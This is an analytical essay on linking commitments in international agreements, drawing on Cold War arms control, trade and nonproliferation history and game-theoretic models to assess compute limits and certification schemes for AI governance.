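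Even a small error rate can end a linked treaty within several years. Suppose the compute limit has a 10% chance of producing a false alarm each year, and any alarm ends both commitments. Technology sharing then has only about a 35% chance of lasting ten years. False alarms also weaken deterrence, because states that expect the agreement to collapse anyway have less to lose by cheating. At d = 0.5, linking the commitments no longer deters cheating if the yearly chance of a false alarm exceeds 20%.

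Under a more forgiving rule, linkage can help even when the markets are identical, unlike in Bernheim and Whinston's result. Thomas considers firms that respond mildly to one bad signal and harshly to two at once. A firm that cheats in one market then risks severe punishment if the other market happens to slump. Kobayashi and Ohta (2012), in *Optimal collusion under imperfect monitoring in multimarket contact*, find that under the best symmetric strategy the total loss from noisy monitoring is no greater than the loss in the single most tempting market.

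But the rule works only if there is some noise. If false alarms are rare, two almost never coincide, so a firm can cheat in one market and blame bad luck. If one market is very noisy, linking it to a clear one can be worse than keeping them separate. A government should therefore hesitate before tying a reliable incident hotline to a compute limit that often raises suspicions.

These models also assume that both sides see the same signals. *Repeated Multimarket Contact with Private Monitoring* (2016) points out that theorists know much less about cases where each side has its own noisy evidence. Accusations between governments are usually such cases, because the accuser relies on intelligence it will not show and the accused knows what it did.

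In the 1980s, for example, the United States said that a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk violated the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which required early-warning radars to stand at the edge of a country's territory and face outwards. A Soviet paper, *Considerations On issues relating to “violations” of the ABM Treaty*, complained that the Americans had rejected every explanation, and pointed to a new American radar in Greenland. Soviet officials privately acknowledged in 1986 that the accusation was correct, but an innocent government might have replied in much the same way.

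A breach can also spread between agreements with different parties. *Linkage Politics* models how a defection in a domestic game can trigger a breakdown of international cooperation, and how an international defection can do the same to domestic cooperation. For example, an AI company that secretly broke its government's testing rules could put that government in breach of a treaty, which would put every commitment tied to the treaty at risk.

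### Proportionate responses

The obvious remedy is to make the punishment proportionate to the breach. In the example at d = 0.5, a state that exceeds the compute limit gains an extra 3 and loses only 2 in future benefits from the limit, so the other side has to add a penalty of just 1. If it suspends technology sharing for one year, the cheater loses another 2, which is enough if inspectors catch at least three quarters of violations. Sharing can then resume, and the states can reserve permanent suspension for a government that breaks both commitments.

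World trade rules can allow a state to punish a breach on one issue by suspending its obligations on another, without ending the whole trading relationship. Limão notes that Ecuador won authorisation to suspend its intellectual-property obligations to the European Union in retaliation for EU policy on bananas. Ecuador had a tribunal to decide that its complaint was justified, but the United States and China would lack one in a dispute over a secret training run.

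Governments may also lack a suitable response to a violation. Before the ABM Treaty's five-year review in 1988, national security adviser Colin Powell told President Reagan that officials had not identified any appropriate proportionate responses to the radar (*Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Powell)*). A participant in a National Security Planning Group meeting said that the government was "kind of short on programmatic responses" (Office of the Historian, *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting*). That August, Reagan ordered the Defense Department to develop some (Reagan Library, 1988). The United States had accused the Soviet Union of a serious violation before deciding how to respond. AI negotiators could avoid this by agreeing on a scale of responses in advance.

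Some penalties also hurt the state that imposes them. Closing an incident hotline because the other side skipped its safety tests would leave both countries less safe. In Gan's model, the victim of a secret advance responds by restarting its own AI development, and this threat works only if the victim is better off restarting than continuing to wait. Restarting is better under the baseline values, but if a race from the start of the pause carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, the leader would rather stay paused. A follower that knows this has no reason to fear the response until about six months of safety research has made a race less dangerous.

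Probably the best argument for enforcement linkage in AI is that it lets a government punish a secret training run by suspending technology sharing or tariff cuts, without joining a dangerous race. These penalties can still hurt a cheater if the violation is discovered too late for the other side to catch up, unless the cheater's lead in AI is by then so large that it no longer needs what the other side could withhold.

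## What did American and Soviet negotiators gain and lose by linking arms talks?

Between 1969 and 1987, American and Soviet leaders repeatedly made arms agreements conditional on other issues. The tactic tended to work when the side using it could do without the agreement and the other side badly wanted it. It tended to fail when both sides wanted the agreement, because withholding it then hurt both. White House papers and Politburo notes from the time show what the leaders hoped to gain from three such links, and how far each one fell short.

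### Arms talks and Soviet conduct elsewhere

When Nixon became president in January 1969, the Soviet Union was pressing for talks on strategic weapons, the long-range missiles and bombers that each superpower could use to destroy the other. The previous administration had tried to keep such talks separate from crises elsewhere. Nixon ended that policy in a letter to the secretary of defense on 4 February, published in the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations, 1969-1976, Volume I, Foundations of Foreign Policy*. He wrote that Soviet leaders could not expect cooperation in one area while they exploited tension in another, so the date of any arms talks should depend partly on progress in the Middle East and in the Paris negotiations over Vietnam. He wanted to keep open, at least in public, the possibility that "there may be no talks at all".

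Kissinger explained the reasoning to reporters two days later. He said that political conflicts, rather than the balance of arms, had caused almost all the dangerous crises of the previous twenty years. An arms agreement without political progress could become a "safety valve" that made those conflicts safer to continue. Nixon gave a recent example in his letter. In 1968 the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, asked to see President Johnson to tell him about the invasion of Czechoslovakia, and got an appointment at once because Johnson thought he was coming to fix the date of a summit.

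Nixon soon softened the policy. On 19 February he told congressional leaders that progress on political problems was not "a condition" of progress on arms. Nine days later he told the French president, Charles de Gaulle, the same thing, but added that he opposed an arms agreement without political progress. This vagueness was probably useful, because a strict condition would have obliged Nixon to turn down an arms agreement he wanted whenever Moscow declined to help in Vietnam. By July he had given way on timing. In *Letter From President Nixon*, he told Gerard Smith, who was to lead the American delegation, to explore limits on all strategic weapons, offensive and defensive. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened that November, while the war in Vietnam continued.

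Nixon hoped that linkage would make Moscow press North Vietnam to settle. Kissinger later called that hope premature in *Foreword to Soviet-American Relations*. Dobrynin's reports show that in 1969 the Soviet leaders saw the war as a way to put pressure on the United States, which Kissinger calls "reverse-linkage". They tried it again when Nixon proposed a summit, saying they would agree to one only if talks about access to West Berlin made progress.

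The Berlin link failed because the Soviet Union needed a Berlin agreement more than the United States did. Moscow highly valued the treaties West Germany had signed with the Soviet Union and Poland, but the West German parliament would not ratify them until the powers had settled access to Berlin, and Washington could delay a settlement. In July 1971, Kissinger secretly visited Beijing. Once the visit became public, Soviet leaders had to worry about an American partnership with China, and plans for the summit moved forward quickly.

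The best evidence that linkage could work comes from May 1972. Two weeks before the Moscow summit, Nixon expanded the bombing of North Vietnam, a Soviet ally, and mined its harbours. The Soviet leaders received him anyway. According to Kissinger, they needed the summit to balance Nixon's earlier visit to Beijing, and the German treaties were still awaiting ratification. He thought their decision to receive Nixon isolated Hanoi and almost certainly contributed to the later breakthrough in the Vietnam negotiations.

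Kissinger is hardly a neutral judge of his own policy, and his account gives much of the credit to China and the German treaties. In May 1972, Nixon took the risk that the Soviet leaders would withhold arms control from him, but he was not withholding it from them. They went ahead because they had more to lose from a cancelled summit.

A government can also lose control of a link, as happened with trade. Nixon and Kissinger offered the Soviet Union normal tariffs as a reward for restraint abroad. In 1974 Congress tied those tariffs to Jewish emigration instead, and Moscow rejected the trade agreement on those terms. Quiet diplomacy had been working better. The Soviet Union had let about 400 Jews leave in 1968 and nearly 35,000 in 1973. The White House had already accepted that trade should depend on Soviet behaviour, so it had trouble arguing that Congress could not choose which behaviour.

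### SALT II and Afghanistan

President Carter and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed a second strategic arms treaty, SALT II, in June 1979. It needed Senate approval, and nineteen senators raised serious concerns in a letter, according to the Office of the Historian. In December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. On 3 January 1980 Carter asked the Senate to delay its debate, but maintained that ratification was in the national security interest of the United States (American Presidency Project, *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty Statement by the White House Press Secretary*, 1980). He also announced delays to new consulates and to most of the cultural and economic exchanges under consideration (*Address by President Carter to the Nation*).

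The Senate never approved the treaty, and delaying it did not get Soviet troops out of Afghanistan, where they stayed until 1989. The delay also hurt the United States, which gave up binding limits on Soviet missiles that Carter wanted. He acknowledged this in a later message to Congress, published by the American Presidency Project, which described 1980 as a year of serious setback for arms control.

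The cost may have been smaller than it looks, partly because the treaty may already have lacked the votes to pass the Senate. Senators and officials disagreed about this at the time, according to a January 1980 press report in the CIA's files. If the votes were missing, Carter punished Moscow by holding back a treaty that he could not have gotten ratified.

SALT II's limits outlived the treaty. The United States observed them without ratifying it until President Reagan ended this policy in May 1986. In the Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Directive 260*, Reagan gave Soviet violations of arms agreements as the main reason, not Afghanistan. American forces stayed within the limits until 28 November 1986, when the Air Force deployed one more bomber with cruise missiles than the treaty allowed. Even then, American officials had told the Soviet side that they would not deploy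 more strategic missiles and bombers than it did, as long as the threat did not change significantly. Linkage had destroyed the legal commitment, but each side's interest in restraining the other preserved much of the practice for almost seven years.

### A permanent treaty and a five-year freeze

The first round of SALT raised a different problem, because both sides wanted an agreement but disagreed about which weapons to settle first. Soviet negotiators wanted to limit missile defences before offensive missiles. The United States had better defensive technology, but the Soviet Union was building offensive missiles quickly and catching up. An early deal on defences alone would have stopped the competition in which the Soviet Union was behind and let it keep building offensive missiles.

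The American government wanted to limit missile launchers and missile defences together for the same reasons. It had stopped adding launchers, so a freeze would mostly restrain the other side. Its missile defence programme was also the best thing it had to trade, and if it gave that up first, Moscow would have had little reason to stop building. According to a note accompanying Nixon's instructions, Smith told Nixon in 1969 that a comprehensive freeze near existing levels would serve American security better than narrower ones.

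The two issues were also connected in substance. A country with good missile defences might strike first and hope to shoot down the few missiles its victim had left. A rival that feared such an attack would want more missiles, so limiting defences reduces the need for offensive weapons. Growth in offensive weapons, in turn, makes defences more attractive.

In May 1971, the two governments reached a compromise to concentrate on a treaty about defences while also agreeing on some limits to offensive weapons. On 26 May 1972, Nixon and Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty, which had no end date, and a five-year agreement on offensive missiles. The missile agreement (Federation of American Scientists, *Interim Agreement*, 1972) barred both sides from starting to build new silos for intercontinental missiles after 1 July 1972. It also allowed the United States up to 710 missile launchers on submarines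 and the Soviet Union up to 950. Both sides could still modernise their missiles, and both did so by putting more warheads on each one.

The negotiators linked the start of the two agreements, but neither text linked their end. The interim agreement could take effect only when the governments exchanged ratifications of the ABM Treaty, so Moscow could not get limits on defences without accepting the freeze. After five years the freeze would lapse, while the limits on defences would continue.

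Smith tried to close this gap with a statement on 9 May 1972. He said that if the two sides did not reach a fuller agreement on offensive weapons within five years, American supreme interests could be in jeopardy, which "would constitute a basis for withdrawal from the ABM Treaty", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972). The wording matched the treaty's withdrawal clause, which let a party leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. But the statement was unilateral, so the Soviet Union had not promised to accept the American reading of the clause.

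Both delegations also made one-sided statements about other disputes that they could not resolve. The Americans dropped their demand for a ban on mobile land-based missiles, then declared that deploying any during the agreement's five years would be inconsistent with its objectives. When they could not get a common definition of a "heavy" missile, they announced their own. The Soviet delegation claimed a right to more submarines if America's NATO allies built more, and Smith rejected the claim twice. These statements made it easier to sign in May 1972, but they left each side with positions that the other had never accepted.

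The five years ended in October 1977 without a fuller agreement, but the United States stayed in the ABM Treaty until 2002, when it left for other reasons. Both governments announced that they would keep observing the expired freeze, and they continued negotiating until they signed SALT II in 1979, almost seven years after the freeze began.

The United States most likely never carried out Smith's threat because it no longer had much to gain from leaving the treaty. It had closed its only missile defence site in 1976, so withdrawal would have freed it to build defences it did not want, and freed the Soviet Union to build them too. Withdrawal would probably also have ended the talks on offensive weapons, which the threat was meant to advance. Soviet negotiators could easily see that leaving was worth less to the United States than it had been in 1972.

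The statement may still have been worth making. Smith used it to promise that the administration would report this position to Congress, where legislators might otherwise have objected to trading a permanent commitment for a temporary one. The United States also gained by refusing to sign a treaty on defences alone, because it got five years of limits on Soviet launchers that such a treaty would not have contained. If it made a mistake, it was to rely on a future government to give up one useful agreement because another was late.

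### Gorbachev's package at Reykjavik

Fourteen years later the roles had reversed, and the Soviet Union was demanding linkage. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, proposed in January 1986 to abolish all nuclear weapons in three stages. Reagan took the idea more seriously than most of his officials did, but his reply in February addressed only the part on medium-range missiles. These were the Soviet SS-20s, which could hit Western Europe, and the Pershing II and cruise missiles that the United States had been deploying there since 1983. The Pershing IIs could reach Soviet targets in minutes. Savranskaya and Blanton recount in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* that Gorbachev compared them to "a gun pressed to our temple".

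At Reykjavik, on 11 and 12 October 1986, Gorbachev offered Reagan a three-part package. The two sides would halve their strategic weapons. They would eliminate medium-range missiles in Europe, and the Soviet Union would keep only 100 warheads on such missiles in Asia. In return, the United States would keep to the ABM Treaty and confine its Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) to the laboratory. SDI was a programme to develop missile defences, partly in space. Gorbachev also dropped an old demand to count British and French missiles. Reagan would not accept the limits on SDI, and the summit ended without an agreement.

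Two days later Gorbachev reported to the Politburo, the Soviet Communist Party's ruling committee. He argued that the Soviet Union had offered so much that it needed complete guarantees of its security, which only agreement on every proposal would provide, according to working notes in the National Security Archive's *Session of the Politburo of the CC CPSU* (1986). He warned the Foreign Ministry against tricks and insisted on "only the package".

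Others admitted they had been tempted to split the package. Yegor Ligachev had first wondered why they could not settle medium-range missiles separately, if those missiles were such a danger. He decided against it because "then Europe would slip away". Ligachev probably meant that European governments would stop pressing Washington about SDI once the missiles aimed at them were gone. Lev Zaikov, who oversaw the defence industry, said a separate agreement had "looked attractive" at first. Andrei Gromyko, the former foreign minister, said they had weighed each concession like gold, and that the linkage between the concessions was "as necessary as the air".

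The notes also show that Gorbachev reminded his colleagues of their plan from before the summit, which was either to reach an agreement or to expose the American position to the world. Much of the meeting was about propaganda. A package that the Americans were likely to refuse suited the second aim quite well.

### How the Soviet Union untied the package

In the following months the package produced little except American complaints. In the directive on Soviet violations, which his staff circulated in mid-February 1987, Reagan called the Soviet insistence on a single package "a major step backward" and said it was meant to kill SDI. When a group of prominent Americans, including Kissinger, visited Moscow early that month, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the Soviet General Staff, told them that the package still stood. They answered that further progress would require separate negotiations,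 according to the National Security Archive (2019).

Alexander Yakovlev, one of Gorbachev's closest advisers, drew on that visit in a long memorandum of 25 February. It contains the strongest surviving argument for untying the package, and that argument is mostly political. The American right was powerful and the Iran-Contra scandal had weakened Reagan, so Yakovlev argued that Gorbachev had to make a large move soon if he wanted any arms agreement before Reagan left office in January 1989. He thought a separate agreement on medium-range missiles would not harm Soviet security and would make a treaty on strategic weapons more likely. It would also help in Europe, where the Soviet Union's imminent return to nuclear testing would look bad.

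The Politburo debated the question the next day. Gorbachev said that the Geneva talks were reaching a dead end. Gromyko suggested taking the SS-20s out of the package, though he considered this a step backwards. Ligachev, who had argued in October that Europe would slip away, now asked what the Soviet Union would lose. Gorbachev replied, "We need SS-20s to delay the deployment of SDI." He also asked whether they could trade the missiles for an agreement on Afghanistan, but Dobrynin told him that the Americans did not want either one. The National Security Archive's *On Soviet-American Relations and Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Armaments* (1987) records that Gorbachev had decided to untie the package by the end of the discussion.

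The National Security Archive suspects that the leaders settled the matter privately before the meeting. If so, the debate shows which arguments they thought would persuade their colleagues. Even so, they had little faith in their own package by then. Gromyko remarked that it would take a lot of brains for America to accept a comprehensive settlement, and Dobrynin answered that they had not been counting on that either.

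SDI had also become less frightening. Soviet scientists such as Evgeny Velikhov and Roald Sagdeev doubted that the technology would work. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, whom Gorbachev had recently released from exile, argued publicly for settling medium-range missiles separately. If SDI was not much of a threat, the Soviet Union had less reason to offer a concession on those missiles to stop it.

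On 28 February the Soviet negotiator Yuli Vorontsov gave his American counterpart a paper that took medium-range missiles "out of the block of issues". In the paper, reproduced in the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Delegation to the Nuclear and Space Talks in Geneva* (1987), the Soviet government proposed a separate agreement without delay, on the terms the two sides had reached at Reykjavik. It recalled American assurances that such an agreement would be easy once it was no longer tied to the other issues, and said this was a good opportunity to prove it "by deeds".

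Gorbachev had unlinked only one of the three parts. The paper still made cuts in strategic weapons depend on keeping weapons out of space. Vorontsov told the American adviser Paul Nitze the same day that the two sides were not far apart on strategic weapons, but that Washington would not deal with the limits on space weapons that Moscow wanted.

### From the separate offer to two treaties

Bargaining continued after the separate offer. In April 1987 Secretary of State George Shultz asked the Soviet Union to include shorter-range missiles, among them the new Oka. Soviet tests had shown that the Oka had a range of only 400 kilometres, below the 500-kilometre minimum the treaty would set. Shultz replied that if the Oka did not count, the United States would deploy similar missiles in Europe. Gorbachev agreed to include the Oka, and the Soviet Union later had to destroy 239 of the missiles.

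He made this concession without his generals. Akhromeyev, who normally attended such meetings, was invited only to the part after the decision. The defence minister, Sergei Sokolov, called the concession a "state crime". But the generals' grievance was weaker than it sounded, because documents that Savranskaya and Blanton found in a Soviet official's papers put the Oka's real range at up to 600 kilometres in a modified version, and show that the drafters wanted to keep this from the Americans.

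Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December 1987, just over nine months after the separate offer. *Milestones* describes it as the first treaty between the two countries that required them to destroy existing weapons instead of only limiting future ones. The terms grew stricter for the Soviet Union after it gave up the package.

| Issue | Reykjavik package, October 1986 | Separate offer, February 1987 | INF Treaty, December 1987 |
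|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-range missiles in Europe | None | None | None |
| Medium-range missiles elsewhere | 100 warheads each | 100 warheads each | None |
| Shorter-range missiles | Freeze, then talks | Partial withdrawal, then talks | None |
| British and French missiles | Left out | Left out | Left out |
| Limits on SDI | Required | Not required | None |

The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles under the INF Treaty and the United States destroyed 846. These totals exaggerate the Soviet loss, because the American missiles included the Pershing IIs, which were among the weapons Soviet leaders feared most. In an interview published by the Gorbachev Foundation (2012), Gorbachev said his government had come to see its own deployment of medium-range missiles as a mistake, since it had allowed the United States to install the Pershings. He therefore lost little by trading the Soviet missiles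 away.

An agreement on strategic weapons took much longer because the Soviet government still required an agreement on space weapons first. Gorbachev wanted to sign a treaty in 1988, but Reagan left office without one. The Soviet Union dropped the requirement in September 1989, and the two sides signed the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, START I, in July 1991. It limited each side to 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads, the ceilings they had discussed at Reykjavik. Before signing, the Soviet side declared that it might leave START if the United States left the ABM Treaty. Smith had made the opposite link in 1972, when the Americans threatened to give up limits on defences if they could not get limits on offensive weapons.

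### Did the package waste time or win concessions?

Linking the talks arguably wasted time. By the Soviet government's account, the two sides had effectively agreed on medium-range missiles in Europe at Reykjavik, so the package delayed a separate treaty by four and a half months. During those months the Iran-Contra scandal broke and Reagan lost much of his political strength at home. An earlier treaty might have allowed time for one on strategic weapons before he left office. Archivists at the National Security Archive (2005) hold that the package and Reagan's commitment to SDI together made a breakthrough at the summit impossible.

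The other view is that the package produced concessions that the later treaty kept. The record supports this, but the concessions were mostly Soviet. According to Savranskaya and Blanton, the Defence Ministry accepted the terms on medium-range missiles at Reykjavik only because the package tied them to limits on SDI. Once the ministry had agreed, Gorbachev could drop the demand for SDI limits and keep the missile terms. His spokesman Andrei Grachev thought the abolition plan of January 1986 had worked similarly. The military had drafted it believing that Washington would refuse, and by adopting it Gorbachev trapped his own generals into supporting deep cuts.

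The Americans treated their side of the bargain as less settled. At Reykjavik they had been willing to stay in the ABM Treaty for ten years, but in May 1987 Reagan instructed his negotiators to offer seven. Gorbachev complained all year that Washington was retreating from what he and Reagan had discussed.

The second reading explains the terms of the INF Treaty better, but it is not a reason to copy Gorbachev's tactics. He offered his concessions on condition that Reagan limit SDI. Reagan refused and got the concessions anyway. When a state offers a concession as part of a package, it reveals that it is willing to make that concession, and the other side still knows this if the package fails. This did Gorbachev little harm because he had come to want the missiles gone for his own reasons, but a government that gave up something it valued would have done much worse.

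Other causes could explain each of these results. China helped save the 1972 summit, SALT II may have lacked the votes before Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, and Gorbachev separated the issues in his package after his view of SDI had changed. The evidence is also uneven, since Kissinger was defending his own record and the Soviet General Staff's archives remain closed.

The setting was also unusual because the two countries had roughly equal arsenals and could count each other's silos by satellite, and in most of these talks only two governments had to agree. The INF Treaty was a partial exception. West Germany owned some shorter-range Pershing missiles, which carried American warheads, and Moscow wanted those eliminated too. The Americans refused to negotiate about an ally's weapons. The dispute held up the treaty until August 1987, when Chancellor Helmut Kohl, after a private plea from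 Reagan, announced that West Germany would give up the missiles.

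## How do packages work when many states must join?

When many governments negotiate, a state can walk out and still benefit from what the others do, which economists call free riding. If twenty countries limit AI training, a twenty-first that stays outside also becomes safer, and its own laboratories can keep growing. When only two governments negotiate, there is no agreement to benefit from if one walks out.

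Conconi points out that trade agreements have the opposite weakness. Members can keep the benefits of low tariffs to themselves, so some may prefer to shut other states out. Participation linkage is meant to use one problem to solve the other, by requiring any state that wants to be in the trade agreement to also accept the commitment it would rather leave to others.

More parties also mean more possible vetoes. Suppose every state has an independent 95% chance of accepting a package. The chance that all of them accept is then about 90% for two states, 36% for twenty, and almost zero for 190. Most treaties avoid this problem by taking effect once a set number of states have joined. Some states may still be indispensable, since a compute limit without the United States or China would restrain very little.

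These difficulties help explain why governments link issues more often in regional trade agreements than in worldwide ones. Conconi cites a study in which more than a third of 279 preferential trade agreements contained enforceable rules on subjects outside the World Trade Organization's mandate.

### Three rules for connecting agreements

*Conditionality, Separation, and Open Rules in Multilateral Institutions* (Conconi 2001) compares three rules for how two agreements can relate. Under conditionality, a state must join both or neither. Under separation, members of one agreement may not punish a state for staying out of the other. Under open rules, states may sign either agreement with whichever partners they like, and may use one as leverage for the other.

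Conconi applies these rules to trade and cross-border pollution, but they can also be applied to trade and a compute limit. Suppose three identical states, A, B and C, are considering a compute limit and a trade agreement. A state that restrains itself gives up 6, and its restraint is worth 4 to every state, including itself. Trade is worth 5 to each state if all three take part, and 4 to each if only two do.

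If all three join both agreements, each gets 12 from safety, loses 6 from the limit and gains 5 from trade, for a total of 11. If C refuses the limit, A and B still keep it because they gain 2 each from doing so, and C gets 8 from safety without limiting itself. If C also keeps the trade, it gets 13, so it does better by refusing. Under conditionality, refusing would lose C the trade and leave it with only 8, so it joins.

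Now suppose that each state loses 10 from restraint instead of 6. Each gets 12 − 10 + 5 = 7 if all three join. If C refuses the limit, A and B would each be 2 worse off by keeping it, so they would drop it, leaving C with only the 5 from trade. Because C knows this, it joins without any threat of a penalty.

Conditionality undermines this because A and B can no longer drop the limit and go on trading. They must keep both agreements or give up both. Keeping both is worth −2 + 4 = 2 to each of them and giving up both is worth nothing, so they keep both. C can then stay outside and get 8, which is more than the 7 it would get as a member, so the rule meant to bring C in gives it a reason to leave.

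| Rule | Restraint costs 6 | Restraint costs 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Conditionality | C joins (11 inside, 8 outside) | C stays out (7 inside, 8 outside) |
| Separation | C stays out (11 inside, 13 outside) | C joins (7 inside, 5 outside) |
| Open rules | C joins only if A and B would shut it out of trade, which costs each of them 1 | C joins (7 inside, 5 outside) |

Separation does no better than open rules in this example, but Conconi describes a case where it can. Sometimes the remaining members can maintain their agreement only by imposing trade sanctions on the state that left. If the rules forbid those sanctions, every member knows the agreement would collapse after a departure, so none can hope to free ride on it.

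Conditionality therefore works best when the hard commitment is a small burden relative to the linked benefit, and when the other states would proceed without a state that refuses. It can backfire when the commitment is a large burden and free riding was never a realistic option. Conconi and Perroni (2000), in *Issue Linkage and Issue Tie-in in Multilateral Negotiations*, likewise find that a formal tie can make an otherwise workable agreement unstable. Conconi concludes that trade conditions may help with small environmental problems but could hinder a climate treaty. For the states that lead in AI, a strict compute limit resembles a climate treaty in this respect.

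The model assumes that states comply with any agreement they sign, and that they can withhold the benefits from a state that refuses to join. Diplomats have often found it hard to exclude states this way.

### The law of the sea

The UN conference that wrote the law of the sea convention met from 1973 to 1982. Many coastal states were extending their territorial waters from 3 nautical miles to 12, which would have put more than a hundred international straits inside those waters. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted their warships and submarines to keep passing freely through the straits. Developing countries wanted a share of the metals on the deep seabed, which only companies from rich countries could hope to mine. The convention gave ships a right of transit through straits and created an international authority to control seabed mining. It allowed no reservations, so a state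 could not accept one part and refuse the other.

President Reagan's administration objected to the seabed mining rules in the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which limited production and required mining companies to sell their technology. In April 1982 the United States and three other states voted against the convention, while 130 voted for it. In March 1983 Reagan announced that the United States would follow the convention's navigation rules anyway.

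The conference's president, Tommy Koh of Singapore, had warned that states could not pick and choose, and Iran declared that only parties would have the new right of transit. But coastal states had little chance of closing their straits to the US Navy, so the United States got the part of the package it wanted without accepting the part it disliked.

Most other industrial countries stayed out too. By late 1993 the convention had the 60 ratifications it needed to take effect, nearly all from developing countries, which would have had to pay for the seabed authority largely by themselves. In July 1994 negotiators adopted a new agreement that removed the production limits and the compulsory sales of technology. They also tied the mining rules to the rest of the convention again, so any state that joined from then on had to accept the revised rules. Germany, Japan, France, China, Britain and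 Russia had all joined by the end of 1997.

The United States signed the 1994 agreement, but the Senate has never approved it. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for mining the international seabed under American law. The package still produced navigation rules that nearly every state follows, including the United States, but it failed to make the United States accept the seabed rules in return.

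### The Uruguay Round

The Uruguay Round offered countries access to markets, which governments can withhold. Conconi notes that in the previous round of trade talks, governments had written separate agreements that bound only the countries that accepted them. The Uruguay Round, which ran from 1986 to 1994, put everything into a single package except for four optional agreements, on civil aircraft, government procurement, dairy products and beef. Many developing countries disliked the package's rules on intellectual property, which could raise the price of medicines, but they wanted to sell more textiles and farm goods.

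When the Uruguay Round of trade talks ended, the United States and the European Community joined the new World Trade Organization and left the old trade agreement, GATT 1947. A country that rejected the package would therefore have lost its guaranteed access to the world's two largest markets.

This fits Conconi's condition, because the rules on intellectual property were unwelcome but less harmful than losing those markets. It was also a threat that made refusing to sign worse for everybody else. More than a hundred governments signed, but this does not prove that each was better off than before the talks began.

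The next round of talks, which opened in Doha in 2001, also required states to accept the results as a whole, but members never completed it. A country that refused the new terms would have kept the market access it had won in 1994, which was probably one of several reasons the round failed.

### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections. In return they get help with civilian nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear-weapon states promise to pursue disarmament under Article VI. The treaty now has 191 parties.

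Conconi's condition explains the membership of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty fairly well. Most countries had no serious plans to build a bomb, so they lost little by giving up the option. India, Pakistan and Israel thought they might need one and never joined, and North Korea joined but later withdrew.

The civilian technology was harder to reserve for members than the treaty's designers had hoped. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporting countries then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to restrict such trade. In 2008, at American urging, the group exempted India, which was still outside the treaty but was too valuable a partner to exclude.

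Membership did not prevent misuse either. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that Iran was a party when it began a secret weapons programme, which an opposition group exposed in 2002.

The disarmament promise caused a different problem, because Article VI sets no deadline for it, while states without nuclear weapons gave up the right to acquire them as soon as they joined. Inspectors also check that these states comply. Until 1995 these states could at least threaten not to extend the treaty, but that year they agreed to extend it indefinitely.

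The dispute continued in May 2026, when the treaty's review conference failed to agree on a final document for the third time in a row. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the five nuclear-weapon states, despite many disagreements, worked together to remove specific disarmament steps from the draft. The draft shrank from 13 pages to 8. One item that disappeared was a reference to human control over nuclear weapons, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). Presidents Biden and Xi had affirmed that principle only eighteen months earlier.

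Even the shorter draft failed, mainly over one sentence saying that Iran could never acquire nuclear weapons. Flatoff and Kimball report that the American delegation insisted on the sentence and Iran refused. Under a consensus rule, their disagreement was enough to block a document that 191 states had an interest in.

The United States then proposed adopting seven paragraphs on improving the review process separately. According to the United Nations account, Japan agreed, but Russia rejected the idea and China objected to selecting "part of the package". Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) adds that Iran also blocked a decision on procedure alone. The conference therefore failed to adopt even its least controversial results.

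The treaty's obligations remain in force, and most parties still say they support it, so the bargain has lasted despite the failed conferences. But its history should make states cautious about an AI treaty in which most countries accept limits now and the leading countries promise to share or disarm later. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters afterwards that nuclear-weapon states were wrong to assume others would keep their half of the bargain regardless.

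### Certifying countries for AI safety

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a certification scheme in which national regulators would license AI developers, large training runs, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. An International AI Organization would set minimum standards and certify countries whose laws met those standards and worked in practice.

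Aviation already has a system of this kind. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well governments oversee their airlines but cannot punish governments that fall short. The United States can bar those countries' airlines, and China and the European Union have similar policies.

Harack (2024), in *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification*, calls the two versions of the AI plan basic and strong enforcement. In the basic version, each certified country decides for itself whether to restrict AI trade with uncertified ones. This is close to open rules, and each government may hope that others will bear the cost of punishing an outsider. In the strong version, a country must write the restrictions into its own law before it can be certified. Punishment is then automatic unless governments act together to avoid it.

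Conditionality seems workable here for most countries. A state with no frontier developers gives up little by regulating them, and the organisation would monitor companies for governments that lacked the staff to do so. In exchange, the state could sell AI products in the largest markets and perhaps import advanced chips.

Strict standards, by contrast, would burden the United States and China the most, while their large home markets would make exclusion easier to bear. Excluding either would also hurt the countries that did it. Trager and colleagues accept that the departure of a key state could set off a cascade that weakens or ends the strong version. The other members would have to cut their AI trade with the state that left, and some would probably give up their certificates instead.

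They also note that the permanent members of the UN Security Council broadly agree on aviation and stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, but agree less on AI regulation. They suggest starting with a small group of states if necessary. This group would give its members an alternative if wider talks failed, which could make a reluctant country more willing to compromise.

The import ban may be difficult to enforce. A customs officer can turn away an aircraft part from an uncertified factory, but a program written with an uncertified model looks like any other program. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods and that export controls would have to develop further.

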